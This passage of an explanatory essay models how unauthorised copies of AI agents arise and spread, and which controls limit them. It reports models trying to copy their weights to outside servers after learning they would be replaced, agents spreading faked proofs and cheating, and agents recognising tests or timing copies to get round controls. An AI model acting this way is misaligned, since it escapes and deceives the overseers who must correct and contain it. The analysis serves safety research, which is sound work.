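If a population starts with 100 authorised agents, and *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.01, the expected number of unauthorised agents is 1 after one generation and 1.7 after two. After 20 generations it is about 55, compared with about 3,800 authorised agents. Every unauthorised lineage is dying out, since its expected size halves each generation, but the authorised population keeps starting new ones. In the long run there are 1.4 unauthorised agents for every 100 authorised ones, and both populations grow by 20% per generation.

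The formula also shows which control would help most in this example:

| Change to the system | Unauthorised agents after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Unauthorised agents leave no successors (*b* = 0) | 32 |
| Half as many escapes (*c* = 0.005) | 27 |
| The authorised population stays at 100 (*a* = 1) | 2 |

Even stopping every unauthorised agent from copying itself leaves more than half of the problem. Halving the number of escapes, which is closer to what a protected germline does, works slightly better. Capping the authorised population works best by far, but a company that sells the agents' services is unlikely to want a cap.

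Even with a cap, the burden keeps accumulating. If Cadotte's burden is the number of unauthorised agents present, summed over the generations, each escape adds 1/(1 − *b*) to it, or 2 in this example. The burden therefore stays finite only if the total number of escapes does. It can grow without limit even when escapes become rarer, for example if one agent escapes in the first generation and the expected number then falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on.

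### When every separate test passes

Testing lineages one at a time can miss growth that depends on cooperation. One lineage might be good at obtaining passwords and another at finding storage, and neither might be able to spread alone. In Cadotte's example, a lineage's size changes each generation by a factor of

$$m(x) = 0.75 + 0.75\,\frac{x}{1+x}$$

where *x* is the size of the other lineage, in arbitrary units. Alone, each lineage shrinks by a quarter per generation. If *x* is above 0.5, however, *m* is above 1 and the lineage grows. Two lineages that start with one unit each reach a combined 128 units after 15 generations, whereas either one alone would have fallen to 0.013.

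Cadotte also simulated individual agents that reproduce at random, starting with 256 in each lineage. After 12 generations, lineages on their own had shrunk to about eight agents on average. When two lineages could help each other, both grew in all 32 runs, by roughly twentyfold on average. Combined starting size does not reliably predict the danger. In the mathematical version, lineages starting at 2 and 0.1 units die out, while lineages starting at 1 and 0.25 units eventually grow enormously.

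Switching between two rules that are each safe on their own can also cause growth. Suppose agents run in two pools of computers. Under the first rule, each agent in pool 1 leaves two successors in pool 2, and agents in pool 2 leave none. The second rule is the reverse. If either rule stays in force, the population dies out within two generations. If the operator starts with the first rule and switches every generation, 100 agents in pool 1 become 102,400 after ten generations.

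This example is contrived, since the switches have to keep exactly in step with the agents, so Cadotte examines a less extreme version in which every agent leaves an average of at least 0.1 successors in each pool under either rule. Of the 256 possible schedules lasting eight generations, 58 produce long-run growth when repeated. Keeping each rule in force for at least two generations guarantees decline. An operator might rarely choose a dangerous schedule by chance, but an agent that could choose when to copy itself might look for one.

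A test can also go out of date if selection makes a leakier variant more common, and Cadotte calculates how long this takes to break a safety limit. Let *f*₀ be the initial share of a leakier variant, *f*\* the share at which the average reaches the limit, and *R* the number of successors the leakier variant leaves for each one left by the other. The limit holds until

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\ln R}\,\ln\frac{f^*(1-f_0)}{f_0(1-f^*)}$$

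Suppose nine-tenths of agents have a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy at each opportunity, the other tenth have a 51% chance, and the limit on the average is 11%. The average starts at 6% and reaches the limit when the leakier variant makes up a fifth of the population (*f*\* = 0.2). If that variant leaves twice as many successors as the other, the population exceeds the limit in the second generation. If it leaves only 5% more, the population exceeds the limit in the 17th.

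A defence can speed this up by suppressing the wrong agents. Suppose the two variants at first reproduce equally fast and have ten opportunities per generation between them. Cadotte's figures imply 4.8 unauthorised copies over eight generations. Now suppose a defence halves the safer variant's reproduction, but the leakier one evades it. If opportunities disappear along with the safer agents, the total falls slightly, to 4.3. If the surviving agents take over those opportunities, it rises to 22. The second case seems more likely in a business that divides a fixed amount of work among whichever agents are left.

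### What a certificate guarantees

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask for perfect control. Cadotte instead offers what he calls certificates, mathematical proofs that, given certain assumptions, the expected damage from imperfect control stays below some figure.

The main certificate requires the authorised population to shrink, on average, to at most a fraction *q* of its size each generation under every permitted rule, apart from new agents that people add. Let *W*₀ be the initial number of authorised agents and *sₜ* the most that people add in generation *t*. (Cadotte allows different weights for different kinds of agent.) Suppose each agent makes at most one attempt to create a successor, the chance that an attempt produces an unauthorised agent is at most *ε*, and each unauthorised agent adds at most *d* to the damage. Then

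$$\text{expected damage} \le \frac{\varepsilon d}{1-q}\Big(W_0+\sum_t s_t\Big)$$

Cadotte applies this to a service that runs 100 coding agents in two pools. Each agent makes one attempt, then stops, with at most a 75% chance of creating an authorised successor. The expected number of attempts over the whole run is therefore at most 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400. In pool 1, 1% of attempts produce an unauthorised agent, which takes four units of work to quarantine. In pool 2, 5% do, but each takes only one unit. The expected quarantine work per attempt is at most 0.05 units in either pool, so the expected total is at most 20 units, however the operator switches between rules.

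Testing each rule separately would have suggested a limit of 8.75 units, but alternating them can produce an expected 18.3 units. The certificate covers this because it applies to every permitted sequence of rules. But it becomes much less precise if the operator knows only the worst figures for the service as a whole. With a 5% chance of escape and four units of work per escape, the certificate gives a limit of 80 units.

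The long-run guarantee applies only to an authorised population that eventually dies out. If the service adds even one agent per generation, the expected work grows indefinitely. A company with a growing population of agents could still calculate a limit for the next month or year, but not a permanent one.

The certificate also limits only the average, so individual runs can be much worse. An expected value of 20 units allows a 20% chance of 100 units. In another of Cadotte's models, a coin toss chooses between two rules each generation. The average population settles at about 0.2 units, but every run will eventually exceed any limit, because a long enough streak of alternating rules is bound to occur.

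The hardest part is justifying the inputs. *ε* has to hold for every descendant that the rules allow, and Cadotte gives an example in which an agent's copying rule remains safe after one permitted change but not after two. Testing only the agent and its immediate successors would miss this. Agents that recognise tests could also make *ε* look smaller than it is. Cadotte describes checking such assumptions for real agents as an open problem. For now, the framework is more useful for identifying which numbers developers need to control than for proving that a particular system is safe.

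### How many routes lead to the next generation?

An animal's body cells have almost no route to the next generation except the germline, though a few cancers spread between hosts. An AI agent can pass its traits to others through its weights, code, instructions, stored memory, tools, and the notes and messages it writes. Cadotte therefore distinguishes limiting a lineage's growth from closing every route by which it can produce descendants and pass on traits. Rana and Singh's ancestry records would cover many of these routes, but their list omits ordinary messages between agents.

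The HUN-REN statement also points out that AI systems can inherit traits their predecessors acquired. An agent can write down a new method, and a successor can use it the same day. According to Cadotte, successors in Anthropic's experiments on replication inherited and revised their parents' working notes, and performance improved over the generations. Developers have good reason to allow this, because agents with useful notes do better work.

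Some routes transmit much more of an agent's abilities and habits than others. A copy of an agent's weights and software reproduces most of its abilities, but notes may transmit a habit only weakly. In Vaid's experiments, new agents that inherited notes from an agent exposed to cheating cheated only slightly more often than agents without that history. But DeepMind's agents spread a method of faking proofs through a shared library within half an hour, without any agent having to copy itself. Limits on copying weights would therefore block an important route but would not have prevented that episode.

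Designers could imitate a germline more closely by keeping one protected master copy of the weights, instructions and tools. Every agent would start from this copy, and the system would erase the agent's memory after each job. The working agents would then resemble body cells, because nothing they picked up would reach later agents. They also couldn't learn from one another's experience. If the developer trained the next master copy on records of their work, later agents could still inherit their habits.

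A flaw in the master copy would reach every agent, just as a harmful mutation in an egg or sperm reaches every cell of the offspring. Protecting the master copy helps only if it is sound, so developers would need to test it especially carefully.

Another approach makes copying less rewarding instead of preventing it. Cadotte describes a framework by Zhu and Wang (2026) in which an agent that splits into several copies must divide its authority among them, and an agent loses its authority when another replaces it. For example, if an agent may spend €1,000, two copies might get €500 each. This resembles policing in insects because it reduces what an agent gains by reproducing. But the framework limits only powers that someone else grants, and two copies can still think and work at the same time.

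None of these controls stops an agent that does harm without copying itself. Cadotte shows this with a model that never contains unauthorised agents, but in which people's welfare falls by a fixed amount each generation until it is below an acceptable level. A guarantee about copying protects people only if there is both evidence linking the number of unauthorised agents to the harm and a separate limit on harm from authorised ones. The number of unauthorised agents is an especially poor guide to harm in an unequal population, where one very capable agent might do more damage than thousands of weak ones.

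### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain resources, copy its weights out of the developer's control, start running on new computers and stay there. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of replicating on their own, but they succeeded at many of the steps involved and were improving quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed AI agents in a "yellow zone" for this risk. Larger models within a family were more likely to replicate successfully, and in a realistic test some open-weight models made more copies than they should have.

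The 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues were the first in which models both broke into a computer and copied the entire working system onto it. The models were following instructions. There is less evidence that models would try this without being told to, though the researchers cite earlier work in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning they would be replaced.

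A copy of a large model needs powerful hardware, which limits where it can run undetected. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether smaller models could replicate without such hardware. They report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already complete many of the steps needed to spread across cheap internet-connected devices, but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026.

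Those tests were easier than the real task. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers removed some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and conclude that the experiments did not show self-replication. This matters because people could stop such a network by switching off the controlling model. Zhou and Freeman worry most about a replicator with no central point to shut off. Their experiments suggest that one may be possible soon, but do not show that it already exists.

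They think such a replicator might take days to double in number. If it took four days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in 40 days and a million in 80. To keep the number steady, defenders would have to clear half of the infected devices every four days. Such growth would put *b* above 1 in Cadotte's model, so an escaped lineage would no longer be dying out, and a single escape could be enough to start a growing population.

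### Who could enforce limits on open-weight models?

A company can refuse to start an unauthorised copy of a model on its own servers. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can download, modify and run the model elsewhere, and the company cannot take the copies back. Cadotte also points out that copying a trained model does not require repeating its training, so the high cost of training does little to limit copying. The absolute and complete control that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want is therefore already impossible for models whose weights are public.

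Once a model is outside its developer's control, enforcement depends mainly on whoever runs the computers and networks it would need. Cadotte suggests requiring cryptographic credentials, restricting access to computing power and allowing agents to run only on particular hardware. A large cloud company could apply such rules to its customers, but the owner of an off-brand TV box probably would not, and the makers of such devices may have little reason to. These defences also weaken as models become more efficient and can run on more kinds of device.

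The situation resembles a contagious cancer more than an ordinary tumour, because the defence has to come from the new host. Cadotte's guarantees similarly do not cover leaked weights or independently run versions of a model unless someone also models the environment those agents enter and their opportunities to reproduce there.

A legal ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports, would deter companies and other identifiable developers. It would do less to stop an anonymous attacker who adapted a public model. Rana and Singh's proposal to link release decisions to explicit thresholds therefore seems most useful for models whose weights are not yet public, since publication is the last step the developer controls.

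Controls imposed after a release may limit the damage without undoing it. South Africa restricted the movement of honeybee colonies in 1993, after the Cape clone had already spread, and has never managed to eradicate it. Unlike beekeepers, device makers can send a security update to every device that accepts one. Devices that never receive updates would remain open to a replicator, much as susceptible savannah colonies are to the clone.
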